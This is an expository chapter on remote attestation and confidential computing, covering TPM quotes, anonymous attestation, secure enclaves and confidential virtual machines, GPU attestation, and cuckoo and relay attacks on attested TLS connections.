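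The file server needs only the attestation service's public key, which it uses to check the signature on the result. It no longer has to interpret every manufacturer's evidence.

In the **passport** pattern, the laptop sends its evidence to the attestation service and gets back a signed result. The laptop can then show that result to the file server, the mail server and any other party that trusts the service, as a traveller shows one passport at many borders.

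In the **background-check** pattern, the laptop sends its evidence to the file server, which forwards it to the attestation service. The service replies to the file server, as a former employer might answer a prospective employer's questions about an applicant.

The passport pattern puts less load on the attestation service, but the laptop may reuse a result that is out of date. If malware arrives after the service signs the result, the file server will keep accepting the result until it expires. With a background check, the file server can ask for new evidence for every request, but the attestation service must be reachable each time. The file server may also see details of the laptop's software that it doesn't need.

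Nonces are only one way to judge the age of evidence. The laptop could add a signed timestamp, but then the server has to trust its clock, and many isolated environments have no clock of their own. A third option is for a central service to send everyone a new identifier at intervals. Each machine includes the latest identifier in its evidence, so nobody has to track a separate nonce for each machine. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can't forge these identifiers but can delay them could still get a verifier to accept old evidence as fresh.

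They also point out that an endorsement does not give a machine permission to do anything. A company may want to admit only the laptops it owns, but a check of only the maker and measurements would also admit a stranger's laptop of the same model with the same approved software.

### Keeping the chip's identity private

An employer is entitled to know which of its laptops is requesting a file, but a newspaper's website isn't entitled to identify its readers this way. If every website received the same certified endorsement key from a laptop, the sites could compare records and reconstruct much of what the laptop's owner does online. Deleting cookies or changing networks wouldn't prevent this, because the key is part of the chip.

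Privacy matters less for some equipment. The Trusted Computing Group gives the example of an industrial valve controller, which has no "right to privacy" and should prove its identity before anyone trusts it with a critical task. In Fedorkow and colleagues' design, manufacturers ship routers with certified attestation keys linked to each router's serial number.

The older way to prevent websites from jointly tracking a personal computer by its attestation key is to use a **privacy certificate authority**, also called an attestation certificate authority. The computer creates a different attestation key for each website. The authority checks the TPM's endorsement key through credential activation, then issues a certificate confirming that the new key belongs to a genuine TPM, without identifying which one. Two websites that compare records therefore find unrelated keys.

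But the authority knows which keys belong to which chip. If it shares its records with the websites, or a thief steals them, that privacy is lost. The laptop also has to contact the authority whenever it needs a new certificate, so the authority must be highly available and highly secure.

Brickell, Camenisch and Chen (2004), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, removed the need to trust this authority with the owner's privacy. Their scheme has two stages:

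- **Joining.** The TPM generates a secret number $f$. An issuer, such as the TPM's maker, checks the endorsement key and signs $f$ without seeing it.
- **Signing.** When a website asks for attestation, the TPM signs its new attestation key and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the TPM knows a number $f$ with a valid signature from the issuer.

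The proof shows the website that the key belongs to one of the issuer's TPMs, but not which one. The issuer can't identify the TPM from the proof either, even if it and the website share all their records. The laptop joins once and can then sign any number of times without contacting the issuer again.

Anonymity makes it harder to block a TPM after someone has extracted its secret. The scheme therefore includes a pseudonym with each signature:

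$$N = \zeta^{f} \bmod p$$

where $p$ is a large prime number. The value $\zeta$ can come from the website's name, in which case the same TPM always has the same pseudonym on that site and an unrelated one elsewhere. It can also be random, in which case even two visits to one site are unlinkable. If someone publishes a stolen $f$, a website can calculate $\zeta^f$ itself and reject any signature with a matching $N$.

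A thief who keeps the stolen $f$ secret is harder to catch. A website that derives $\zeta$ from its name might notice one pseudonym appearing suspiciously often because many fake TPMs are sharing it. A website that allows random values of $\zeta$ gives its users more privacy but can't detect the theft this way.

Neither method hides the contents of the evidence. PCR 1 often includes serial numbers, so a quote that covers it could identify a laptop even if the signature is anonymous. A list of exact software versions can also narrow down whose laptop it is, and may help an attacker choose which known flaws to try.

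### A valid quote from a compromised laptop

If the laptop passes every check, a genuine TPM signed these register values after receiving the nonce, and the log matches them. If the code that took the measurements can also be trusted, the log shows which measured software the laptop loaded, but it may still be wrong to release the file.

The measurements identify the software but do not show that it is correct. *Trusted Platform Module Library* says that a platform may enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately. Likewise, a hash of an AI model's weights identifies a file but does not show how good the model's advice is.

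For example, in 2012 researchers found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, that could let an attacker run code on someone else's computer. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) cites it as CVE-2012-2110, its number in the public catalogue of security flaws. The library misinterpreted certain length values in incoming data and could write past the end of the memory it had set aside. Programs that used the affected functions to read signed email were at risk.

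In this example, the laptop has such a mail program, and its Linux kernel uses IMA to record each program in PCR 10. No other program starts during the morning.

| Time | What happens | PCR 10 | Server's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The kernel measures the mail program and its libraries, then starts it | $X$ | |
| 9:05 | The server sends nonce $A$ | $X$ | Accept |
| 10:00 | A malicious message exploits the bug, and the attacker's code runs inside the mail program | $X$ | |
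| 10:05 | The server sends nonce $B$ | $X$ | Accept |

The nonce proves that the 10:05 signature is new, but $X$ still describes what the kernel loaded at 9:00. The attack loaded no new file, so IMA recorded nothing, and the server sends a confidential file to a laptop that the attacker can already read.

Programmers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. A nonce shows when the TPM signed the evidence, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values in that evidence may be much older. Asking for quotes more often would help against an attacker who restarts the laptop with altered software, but it would not have helped at 10:05.

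Before anyone knew about the OpenSSL bug, the old library's hash belonged among the company's reference values. Once people knew about it, the company could remove that hash, use the record to find every laptop still running the old library, and refuse those laptops until their owners installed the fix.

A quote also omits anything that was not measured, since the TPM records only what other components send it. Many parts of a computer run their own firmware, including network cards, disks, graphics processors and even fans. *Securing the Boot Process* notes that on many servers a management controller starts before the main processor and configures the hardware. If an attacker alters this controller's firmware and nothing measures it, the main processor's log can be complete and correct while the attacker controls the server through that firmware.

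### Measuring properties and running programs

Several proposals try to make attestation describe behaviour, or at least describe more of the machine.

**Property-based attestation** replaces a list of hashes with a statement about what the software does. Sadeghi and Stüble proposed it in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*. A trusted party examines a configuration and certifies that it has some property, such as keeping one user's files separate from another's. The laptop proves that its configuration has that property, possibly without revealing the configuration itself. An update need not break the check, and if the configuration stays hidden, a website can't use it to refuse everyone who runs a rival company's operating system.

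But someone still has to establish that the property holds. Before 2012, an examiner might well have certified that the mail program handled messages safely. Simple properties are easier to establish. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues wrote a checker for the policy file of a system that runs packaged programs on rented servers. It reports which packages the policy permits, which commands the server's host may run, and whether debugging is on, rather than only the policy's hash. A checker can read all of this directly from the file, but it can't detect from the file whether a permitted package has an undiscovered bug.

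**Run-time attestation** measures a program while it runs. One form, control-flow attestation, records the order in which a program moves between its instructions. ReCFA, which Sadri Sinaki and colleagues adapted, adds recording code to a program before it starts. The verifier replays the recorded path against a map of all the moves the program should be able to make. For example, when a function ends, the program should return to the place that called it. If the malicious email made the mail program jump somewhere else, the verifier would see where the path left the map.

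To check a path, the verifier needs a disassembled copy of the program, its map and two more lists of permitted behaviour, whereas an ordinary check needs only a hash. ReCFA's evidence also has no hardware root of trust, so it needs a separate mechanism to show that the recording is genuine. Path checking can also miss attacks that change only data. For example, an attacker who changes the variable that marks a user as an administrator can make the program follow a permitted path for the wrong person. Fedorkow and colleagues left continuous run-time attestation out of their guide because it would have made the problem considerably larger.

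Coker and colleagues (2011), in *Principles of Remote Attestation*, set out five requirements for any such system. The ordinary TPM quote meets them unevenly:

| Principle | What it requires | How a TPM quote does |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh information | Evidence reflects the running system | The signature is fresh, but the measurements may be hours or months old |
| Comprehensive information | Measuring tools can examine the whole system | Mostly covers files as they load |
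| Constrained disclosure | The machine's owner controls who learns what | The choice of PCRs gives only rough control |
| Semantic explicitness | A verifier can work out what the evidence means | Hashes have no meaning without reference values |
| Trustworthy mechanism | The verifier has reason to trust the measuring system itself | Strong for the TPM, weaker for the code that feeds it |

One proposal for getting closer to these requirements is to run the measuring tools in an isolated part of the machine, where they can inspect the main operating system's memory. This would make it harder for malware in the main system to interfere with them. But the tools need a detailed model of what healthy memory looks like, and memory changes constantly. The requirements also sometimes conflict, since evidence that covers more of the machine tends to reveal more about its owner.

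### Opening the software to inspection

The other remedies leave the quote alone and give people better reasons to trust the software behind each hash.

A **reproducible build** compiles software so that the same source code always produces exactly the same binary file. Anyone can then compile the published source, hash the result, and check that it matches the reference value. Without this, a supplier could publish clean source code but distribute a binary with a backdoor, and nobody could tell from the hash. *Securing the Boot Process* argues that users cannot rule out backdoors in firmware whose source is secret.

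Reproducible builds connect a hash to source code, but someone still has to read the source. OpenSSL's public source contained the Heartbleed bug in 2012. Thompson's attack can also go undetected, because people who check a build with the same corrupted compiler will all get the same backdoored binary and agree that it is correct.

A public log of approved software makes it hard to secretly give one victim a special version. System transparency, a design from the VPN company Mullvad, requires a server's owner to sign every firmware and operating system image the server may start and add it to a public log. Anyone can add entries, but nobody can remove them without detection. If the owner starts a server with a backdoored image, either the image appears in the log, where users can find it, or attestation fails. Google's Project Oak has a similar system, in which the client's software checks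 that a program's measurement has a signed endorsement in a log.

A log records published images but doesn't prevent anyone from publishing a bad one. The flawed version of OpenSSL would have appeared in such a log with a valid signature and the right hash. The record is useful only if people examine new entries and can recognise a backdoor. Users also need some way to compare their copies of the log, or a dishonest operator could show one version to the victim and another to everyone else.

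### Trusting the verifier's code

All of these checks run on the verifier, which is also a computer whose software may have bugs. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party could require the verifier to attest itself first. The relying party would then need its own code to appraise the verifier's evidence.

The appraisal code is an attractive target for attackers because it reads data from machines they may control. It is also growing, because each kind of hardware has its own evidence format and cloud companies wrap that evidence in formats of their own. Trustee, an open-source verifier, includes 11 modules for different platforms. They run with the verifier's full privileges and rely on large libraries, including OpenSSL. A bug in any module could let an attacker take over the verifier and make it approve machines on any platform.

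Sadri Sinaki and colleagues built TrustMee to contain this damage. The machine being checked sends its evidence and identifies the program that should verify that evidence. The verifier downloads the program and runs it in a sandbox, which limits what the program can access.

An attacker who controls the machine being checked could supply a checking program that approves everything. The verifier therefore hashes the program before running it and includes the hash in the signed result, along with the public key of whoever signed the program. The company's policy lists which checking programs, or which signers, it accepts for each kind of hardware. The verifier must also choose the policy without relying on the checking program's output. Otherwise, a malicious program could report that its evidence came from an Intel processor and make the verifier apply the Intel rules.

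In tests, TrustMee's sandbox took 3.67 times as long as Trustee's own code to check evidence from AMD processors. Letting the sandboxed program call the verifier's faster cryptographic functions cut the added delay to less than 3 milliseconds. For two Intel technologies, TrustMee was slightly faster than Trustee because it used a different library to check the evidence.

The sandbox must also be sound, and its compiler has had two known bugs that could have let a program escape on ordinary PC processors. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues also accept that TrustMee cannot detect mistakes made by an approved checking program. If a manufacturer signs a checking program that fails to reject expired certificates, the verifier will measure the program correctly, find its hash on the approved list, and sign the wrong answer.

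## How do secure enclaves and confidential virtual machines prove what they run?

Suppose a hospital rents a cloud server to analyse patient records. Even if the server's TPM sent the hospital a quote in which every measurement matched approved software, the cloud company could still read the records. Cloud servers run a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine among several customers' virtual machines, and an ordinary hypervisor can read and change all of their memory. The hospital could use the quote to identify the hypervisor, but it would still have to trust that hypervisor, the rest of the company's software and every employee with administrator access.

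A trusted execution environment (TEE) is part of a processor's memory and execution that the hardware isolates from the operating system and the machine's operator. It removes the cloud company's software from the trusted computing base, so the hospital no longer needs to measure that software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes a design that assumes the hypervisor is malicious. The hypervisor still starts the hospital's virtual machine and gives it processor time, but can read only encrypted data from the virtual machine's memory.

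The hospital must still trust the chip's maker and its own software, since a bug in the hospital's kernel is as dangerous inside a TEE as outside one. It also relies on the cloud company's guards to keep people from tampering with the machine, even though the same company usually runs the hypervisor, which the hospital doesn't trust. A TEE also can't stop the company from switching the machine off.

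### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in 2015. A programmer puts selected code and data into an enclave, a region of memory that the rest of the program and the operating system cannot read. This keeps the trusted computing base small, but the programmer has to divide the program into trusted and untrusted parts.

Later designs isolate a whole virtual machine, so existing programs can run with little or no change, but the trusted computing base then includes the virtual machine's entire operating system. In Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), an Intel-signed program called the TDX module sits between the hypervisor and the confidential virtual machine. AMD's version, Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP), relies on the AMD Secure Processor. This small, separate processor on the same chip starts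 before the main cores and creates a memory encryption key for each virtual machine.

### The launch measurement

The untrusted hypervisor has to load the hospital's virtual machine into memory, and it could load an altered copy. The trusted hardware or firmware therefore measures the virtual machine during loading. On SEV-SNP, the secure processor updates a running digest for each page, normally 4 kilobytes of memory. In simplified form:

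$$D_{i+1} = H(D_i \,\|\, H(\text{page}_i) \,\|\, a_i \,\|\, t_i \,\|\, p_i)$$

Here $H$ is SHA-384, $a_i$ is the address where the page will appear, $t_i$ is its type and $p_i$ its access permissions. The rule resembles extending a PCR, but it also covers each page's address, so loading the right code at the wrong address gives a different digest. Once loading ends, the secure processor fixes the digest and includes it in every later report.

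The digest typically covers the virtual firmware, the kernel and its settings, a small initial set of files, and the starting values of the processor's registers, which determine the first instruction to run. It leaves out the contents of one page that holds random keys for talking to the secure processor, because including them would give each launch of the same software a different digest.

It also leaves out everything that loads later, such as a program on the hospital's disk. TDX has one register for the initial build and four more that software inside the virtual machine can extend to record what loads later, much as it would extend PCRs. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) matches the build register to PCR 0 and assigns the kernel to one of the extendable registers.

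Another option is a virtual TPM, software that imitates a TPM. It usually runs in the hypervisor, where the cloud company could falsify its registers. According to Intel's *Trusted Platform Modules and Measured Boot* (2025), Microsoft's Azure cloud instead uses a TDX virtual machine to protect the virtual TPM. The hospital can then use the TDX evidence to confirm that the virtual TPM is genuine, and use its registers to check the rest of the software.

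### The report data field

When a virtual machine requests evidence, it can supply 64 bytes of its own, which the hardware includes in the signed report as the report data field. The hospital can send a nonce and check that it appears there. The field can also hold the hash of a public key that the virtual machine uses for encrypted connections, or the hash of a document too long to fit.

The hardware signs these bytes without interpreting them. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, point out that a key's hash in valid evidence does not show how the key was generated or whether somebody else has a copy. They cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. A virtual machine that made a key from such numbers could still get a valid report containing the key's hash.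 Filling in this field is not enough to tie evidence securely to a connection, as the next chapter explains.

### From chip secret to signed report

A distant verifier needs a chain of signatures from the report back to the chip's maker. On Intel processors, two small SGX enclaves written by Intel supply the middle of the chain:

1. **The chip secret.** Each processor has a root provisioning key in its fuses, which are tiny one-time switches set during manufacture. Intel keeps a copy.
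2. **The provisioning certification key (PCK).** The processor derives this key from the root key and the version numbers of its firmware. Intel derives the same key from its copy and publishes a certificate for it.
3. **The attestation key.** The quoting enclave generates this key. The provisioning certification enclave, which has access to the PCK, confirms that the quoting enclave is genuine and signs the attestation key's public half with the PCK.
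4. **The local report.** For a TDX virtual machine, the processor produces a report with the measurements and the report data. It protects the report with a secret key of its own, so only software on the same machine can have it checked.
5. **The quote.** The quoting enclave has the processor check the report, then signs it with the attestation key. Anyone with Intel's certificates can now verify it.

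SGX enclaves follow the same process, using their own form of local report. The processors in a multi-processor server need a shared identity, so they generate new platform keys together at first setup. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025) that Intel's registration service receives a copy of the platform's provisioning root key and uses it to issue the PCK certificates. Intel could therefore calculate the PCK of any machine it has registered this way.

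AMD's chain is shorter. The secure processor combines a secret in the chip's fuses with the firmware's version numbers to derive the versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK), and signs reports with it directly. An AMD signing key certifies the VCEK, and AMD's root key certifies the signing key. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) compares the design to DICE, because the read-only start-up code is supposed to pass on only a value derived from the root secret, not the secret itself. But the VCEK depends on version numbers rather than a hash of the code, as in DICE, so AMD's scheme also relies on the chip to reject firmware that AMD did not sign.

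The VCEK identifies a specific chip, which some cloud companies would rather not reveal. AMD offers them a versioned loaded endorsement key (VLEK) instead, derived from a seed that AMD keeps for each company. The VLEK's certificate does not identify the chip.

These keys live in different places, which determines how an attacker can reach them:

| Key | Where it is during use | What an attacker has to break |
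|---|---|---|
| Intel's PCK and attestation key | Inside SGX enclaves, in encrypted main memory | The memory encryption or the enclaves' isolation |
| AMD's VCEK | Inside the secure processor | The secure processor or its firmware |
| Memory encryption keys | Inside the processor chip, hidden from the hypervisor | The chip itself or its firmware |

Someone who can decode the traffic between an Intel processor and its memory can steal the keys that sign evidence. SGX and TDX both depend on the provisioning certification enclave, so Chuang, Seto and colleagues could forge evidence for either with one stolen PCK (*Poster*). Watching an AMD server's memory exposes the virtual machines' secrets but does not directly expose the VCEK, which signs AMD's evidence. Attackers have targeted the secure processor's firmware instead.

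### After a firmware update

When AMD or Intel fixes a flaw in its firmware, it raises the version number, and the machine derives a new key that needs a new certificate. The old key still works, so a machine that never installed the update can produce correctly signed evidence, and the verifier has to set a minimum version. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface (2024)* gives this as the purpose of including the version in the key.

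AMD's report has four version fields, because a machine may be between versions. Suppose version 8 fixes a flaw in version 7, and the cloud company installs it while the hospital's virtual machine is running. The report might then contain:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Launch version | 7 | The virtual machine started on the old firmware |
| Current version | 8 | The fix is now running |
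| Reported version | 7 | The machine still signs with the key for version 7 |
| Committed version | 7 | The cloud company could still go back to version 7 |

The reported version may lag because AMD needs time to publish certificates for the new keys. If the hospital immediately requires a reported version of 8, it will turn away machines that already have the fix. If it keeps accepting 7, it will also accept signatures made with a key that the flaw may have exposed.

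Each field combines the versions of at least four components, including the secure processor's software and the main processor's microcode. Even an up-to-date version number does not show that a particular fix is active, so the newest report format lists which fixes were active at launch and which are active now.

The virtual machine's launch measurement changes when the virtual firmware or the kernel is updated, but not when the processor's firmware is. When the measurement changes, the hospital needs a new reference value.

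### Memory encryption and the loss of freshness

Data is unencrypted inside the processor. The memory controller encrypts it on the way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. An attacker without the key may still learn something from the encrypted data, or replace it with an old copy. Protection against old copies is called memory freshness.

The version of SGX that Intel built into ordinary PCs protected the freshness of memory. Each block of memory had a counter that went up with every write, and the counter was an input to the encryption, so writing the same data twice produced different ciphertexts. But the counters were also stored in memory, so an attacker could have restored an old block together with its old counter. To prevent this, SGX arranged the counters in an integrity tree, as *SecScale* (2024) describes. Counters at each level protected those below, and the processor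 kept the top of the tree on the chip, so an old counter would no longer match the level above it.

The tree was slow and limited the amount of protected memory. The first version of SGX protected 128 megabytes, of which programs could use about 90, according to *Leaking Queries On Secure Stream Processing Systems* (2025). Adding a level multiplied the protected area by eight, but checking a block then took more memory reads, and the tree took up space. Encrypted memory later grew from 512 megabytes to one terabyte, according to Chuang and colleagues. Growth on that scale would have required four more levels.

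Intel removed the tree from its server processors. They use deterministic encryption, as AMD's do, in which the ciphertext depends only on the key, the address and the data. Suppose the hospital's program writes each patient's test result to the same address in turn. With made-up, shortened ciphertexts, the memory would look like this:

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result the program writes | positive | negative | positive | positive |
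| Ciphertext in memory | 8F2A | 61C7 | 8F2A | 8F2A |

Someone who sees only the bottom line of the table learns that patients 1, 3 and 4 had the same result. If that person is patient 1 and knows their own result, they can work out everyone else's. A longer encryption key, which AMD introduced in later processors, would not help because the attack doesn't require breaking the cipher. SGX's counters would have made all four ciphertexts different.

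An attacker who can also write to the memory chips could put 61C7 back after the program stores patient 4's result. The program would then read "negative", and the decryption would look normal.

The makers added other defences to stop malicious software from doing this. A TDX processor returns zeros when the hypervisor tries to read a protected virtual machine's memory. Older AMD processors let the hypervisor read the ciphertext, which made practical attacks possible, but newer ones can hide it. The hospital can require this feature when its virtual machine starts, and the attestation report shows whether it is on.

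SEV-SNP also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page and the address where it should appear. If the hypervisor substitutes another page, the hardware marks the new page as unaccepted, and the virtual machine gets an error when it next uses that address. The virtual machine should then stop, because accepting a second page at the same address would let the hypervisor switch between the two copies.

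TDX can also store a 28-bit authentication code with each 64-byte block of memory. The code detects many direct changes to the memory chips. But its inputs do not include a counter, so an attacker who restores an old block together with its old code will pass the check.

Johnson and colleagues, who work at Intel, compared what SGX protects with and without the tree:

| Protection | With the tree | Without it, against software | Without it, against hardware attacks |
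|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Yes | Yes | Only if the attacker cannot watch the ciphertext change |
| Integrity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Freshness | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column matters if an attacker can fit an interposer, a circuit board between the processor and its memory. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that Intel has discontinued the PC version of SGX, partly for performance reasons. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot restore the missing protection in current processors with a microcode update.

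### Graphics processors

Large AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so protecting only the main processor would leave the models and their users' prompts exposed. Nvidia added a confidential computing mode to its GPUs with the Hopper generation. Much of its design is secret, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from patents, driver code and tests on an H100 GPU.

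Each GPU has a unique identity key in its fuses. At start-up, the GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which the identity key certifies. The GPU signs a report containing 64 measurement records. A verifier checks the certificates, uses Nvidia's online service to check whether any have been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values from Nvidia. If everything matches, the user can allow the GPU to start work.

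That verifier runs inside a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, as does the driver that agrees encryption keys with the GPU. The virtual machine also holds the data before sending it to the GPU. Nvidia's confidential computing mode cannot operate without such a virtual machine. *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of confidential servers, therefore treats the main processor as the trust anchor. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs still use this arrangement, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes checking a TDX quote together with the GPU's report.

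The hospital therefore has to check the main processor's evidence to know that the GPU's verifier is genuine. Someone who can forge that evidence can run a fake, unprotected verifier and present a real report from a GPU in another computer, as Chuang and colleagues did.

Gu and colleagues also tested what the GPU hides from the machine's operator. They tried to read roughly four million locations in the GPU's control registers. In ordinary mode, 7.94% returned non-zero values. In confidential mode, 0.02% still did, a total of 1,042 locations, and Nvidia has not published what most of its registers do. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves some of the accompanying bookkeeping data readable. An operator could track commands by reading this data, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop them by changing it.

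Accounts differ on whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. *C8s* says Nvidia's mode encrypts it, but Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be in plaintext there while the GPU works. They attribute the protection to a firewall against the rest of the machine and to the difficulty of probing memory built into the GPU's package.

### Six designs compared

All six designs below also require users to trust the software they choose to run inside.

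| Design | What it isolates | Who signs the evidence | Who else must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of a program | Intel's quoting enclave | Intel and, on servers, whoever holds the machine |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Intel's quoting enclave | Intel and whoever holds the machine |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | AMD's secure processor | AMD and whoever holds the machine |
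| Arm CCA | A virtual machine, called a realm | The chip's platform key, together with a key for the realm | Arm, the chip's maker and its firmware suppliers |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from a customer's larger one | Amazon's Nitro system | Amazon, as both designer and operator |
| Nvidia's GPU mode | Work on a GPU | The GPU's security processor | Nvidia, plus everyone trusted for the main processor's TEE |

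Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) uses a monitor program to divide memory between realms and ordinary software. The hypervisor cannot change this division directly. Arm licenses its designs to other companies, so a user may have to trust several firms instead of only Intel or only AMD. Sakurai had to test CCA on an emulator because no production hardware was available in 2026.

Amazon's Nitro Enclaves instead protect sensitive data from the customer's own administrators and from malware in the customer's main virtual machine. Amazon's hypervisor enforces the isolation, and Amazon certifies the attestation evidence. A hospital could use an enclave to keep patient records from its own IT staff, but it would have to trust Amazon's claim that Amazon cannot read them.

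## Does the evidence come from the machine at the other end of the connection?

A quote can pass every check and still describe the wrong computer. In *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*, Parno (2008) called this a cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests.

Suppose malware controls the laptop from the earlier examples, and the company's server sends the laptop a nonce. The laptop's own TPM would report the altered bootloader, so the malware forwards the nonce to a second computer, which belongs to the attacker and runs only approved software. That computer's TPM signs the nonce together with its clean register values, and the malware passes this quote to the server. The server finds a genuine certificate, the right nonce and a matching log, and sends the confidential file to the infected laptop.

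A stronger signature would not stop an attacker from substituting evidence from another computer, because a genuine TPM signed that evidence. The endorsement certificate shows that a key belongs to some genuine TPM, but not which computer that TPM is in. Direct anonymous attestation makes the substitution even harder to notice, because it hides which TPM signed.

Parno wrote the user's reasoning out in formal logic and derived a contradiction. Alice knows that nobody has tampered with her computer's hardware, so she can trust any TPM inside it. The infected computer reports that the attacker's TPM is inside it, so she trusts that TPM, and therefore the computer. But the TPM is really in the attacker's hands, where the attacker can open the chip, so she should trust neither. The faulty step is this axiom:

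$$\text{CompSaysOn}(c, t) \rightarrow \text{On}(t, c)$$

It means that if computer $c$ claims to contain TPM $t$, then it does. Malware can make a computer claim anything.

Disconnecting the computer from the network doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can extract the key from the second TPM in advance and give the malware a copy. Timing the reply doesn't work either, because TPMs of that period took half a second or more to sign, and light could circle the earth about four times in the time an average one took.

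Parno preferred a special port wired directly to the TPM, though manufacturers would have had to agree on one. A cheaper option was to print a hash of the TPM's key on the computer's case. A third party could also certify which TPM is in which machine, but it would first have to find that out by one of the other methods.

### Attaching evidence to an encrypted connection

A hospital that rents a cloud server can't read a label on its case. It can try to tie the evidence to the encrypted connection that will carry its patient records. That connection normally uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects most web traffic. In simplified form, the current version opens a connection like this:

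1. The client picks a secret number $x$ and sends $g^x$ with a random nonce.
2. The server picks a secret number $y$ and sends $g^y$. Both sides can now calculate $g^{xy}$, but an eavesdropper cannot.
3. The server sends its certificate, then signs a hash of the conversation so far with the matching private key.
4. Both sides derive the keys for their data from $g^{xy}$ and the conversation.

Attested TLS adds evidence to this exchange, called the handshake. *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes how their product, Cocos AI, does this for confidential virtual machines. The client sends a 64-byte nonce. The virtual machine creates a new key pair for the connection, hashes the public key together with the nonce, and has the hardware sign a report containing that hash in its report data field. The virtual machine then puts the report in its TLS certificate. The client recalculates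 the hash and checks that it matches the one in the report.

This can go wrong in two ways:

| | Where the evidence comes from | Where the connection ends |
|---|---|---|
| Intended connection | The hospital's virtual machine | The same virtual machine |
| Diversion attack | Another genuine machine running the same software | That other machine |
| Relay attack | A genuine machine | The attacker's own program |

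In a diversion attack, the evidence does describe the machine at the other end, but that machine is not the one the hospital meant to reach. It may be in the attacker's own workshop. Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* reports diversion attacks on two designs. One is Intel's RA-TLS, which prepares the evidence before the handshake. It embeds the evidence in an otherwise standard certificate (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026, *PRA-TLS*). The other is a draft internet standard that produces the evidence during the handshake.

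### Seven ways to tie the knot

A second project looked for relay attacks. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) modelled attested TLS in ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks. The attacker in such a model controls the network and can read, block, replay and recombine messages; here, the attacker could also obtain the server's private TLS key. The researchers started from a version in which they had already fixed the diversion attacks, so any remaining failure would be a separate problem.

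Their test was whether the evidence belongs to one connection only:

$$\text{Client}(e, k) \wedge \text{Server}(e, k') \rightarrow k = k'$$

If a client accepts evidence $e$ on a connection with secret $k$, and the server issued $e$ on a connection with secret $k'$, the two secrets must be the same. The researchers set three goals, depending on which secret $k$ stands for:

- **G1:** the shared secret $g^{xy}$.
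- **G2:** the client's handshake key, which encrypts only the client's last message of the handshake.
- **G3:** the client's application key, which encrypts the data the client sends afterwards.

A design that meets G3 also meets G2, and one that meets G2 also meets G1. The designs differ in what the server puts in the report data field:

| | Contents of the field | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
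| 1 | The client's TLS nonce | Meta's original design |
| 2 | A separate attestation nonce | |
| 3 | The early exporter, a value calculated from the client's first message | |
| 4 | The server's public key | |
| 5 | 2 and 3 together | |
| 6 | 2 and 4 together | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Meta's revised design |
| 7 | 2, 3 and 4 together | An early version of the draft standard |

None of the seven prevents relay attacks. Sardar (2026) reported in a message to internet engineers, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, that every design the team had analysed failed even G1.

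A nonce alone doesn't prevent Parno's cuckoo attack. The attacker forwards the hospital's nonce to a genuine machine, collects the evidence, and presents it on the attacker's own connection to the hospital. The early exporter doesn't tie the evidence to $g^{xy}$ either, because both sides can calculate the exporter's value before the server has contributed anything.

Including the server's public key makes the attack harder, because the attacker then needs the matching private key. Suppose the attacker has stolen it from the virtual machine:

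1. The hospital opens a connection, which the attacker intercepts.
2. The attacker passes the hospital's nonce to the genuine virtual machine and receives evidence containing the nonce and the public key.
3. The attacker picks a new secret number, sends the hospital its own $g^y$, and signs the handshake with the stolen key.
4. The hospital checks the evidence and the signature, accepts both, and sends the patient records.

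The attacker can read the records because the attacker chose $y$. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* that the attacker can forward each request to the genuine service and return the correct answer, so the hospital has no reason to suspect anything. Cocos AI does narrow the opportunity by creating a new key pair for every connection, so a key stolen from one connection can't be used in a later one.

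### Attesting after the handshake

Evidence inside the handshake cannot meet G3, because the hardware has to sign it before the application keys exist. Those keys depend on the whole conversation up to the server's final handshake message, including the certificate that contains the evidence.

The researchers first proposed meeting G2 by adding a value to the server's handshake signature. Miladinovic and colleagues planned to adopt this and expected it to stop relay attacks. Sardar and colleagues have since argued that G2 is not enough, because the handshake key doesn't protect any of the client's data, and the client derives it before the server has proved its identity.

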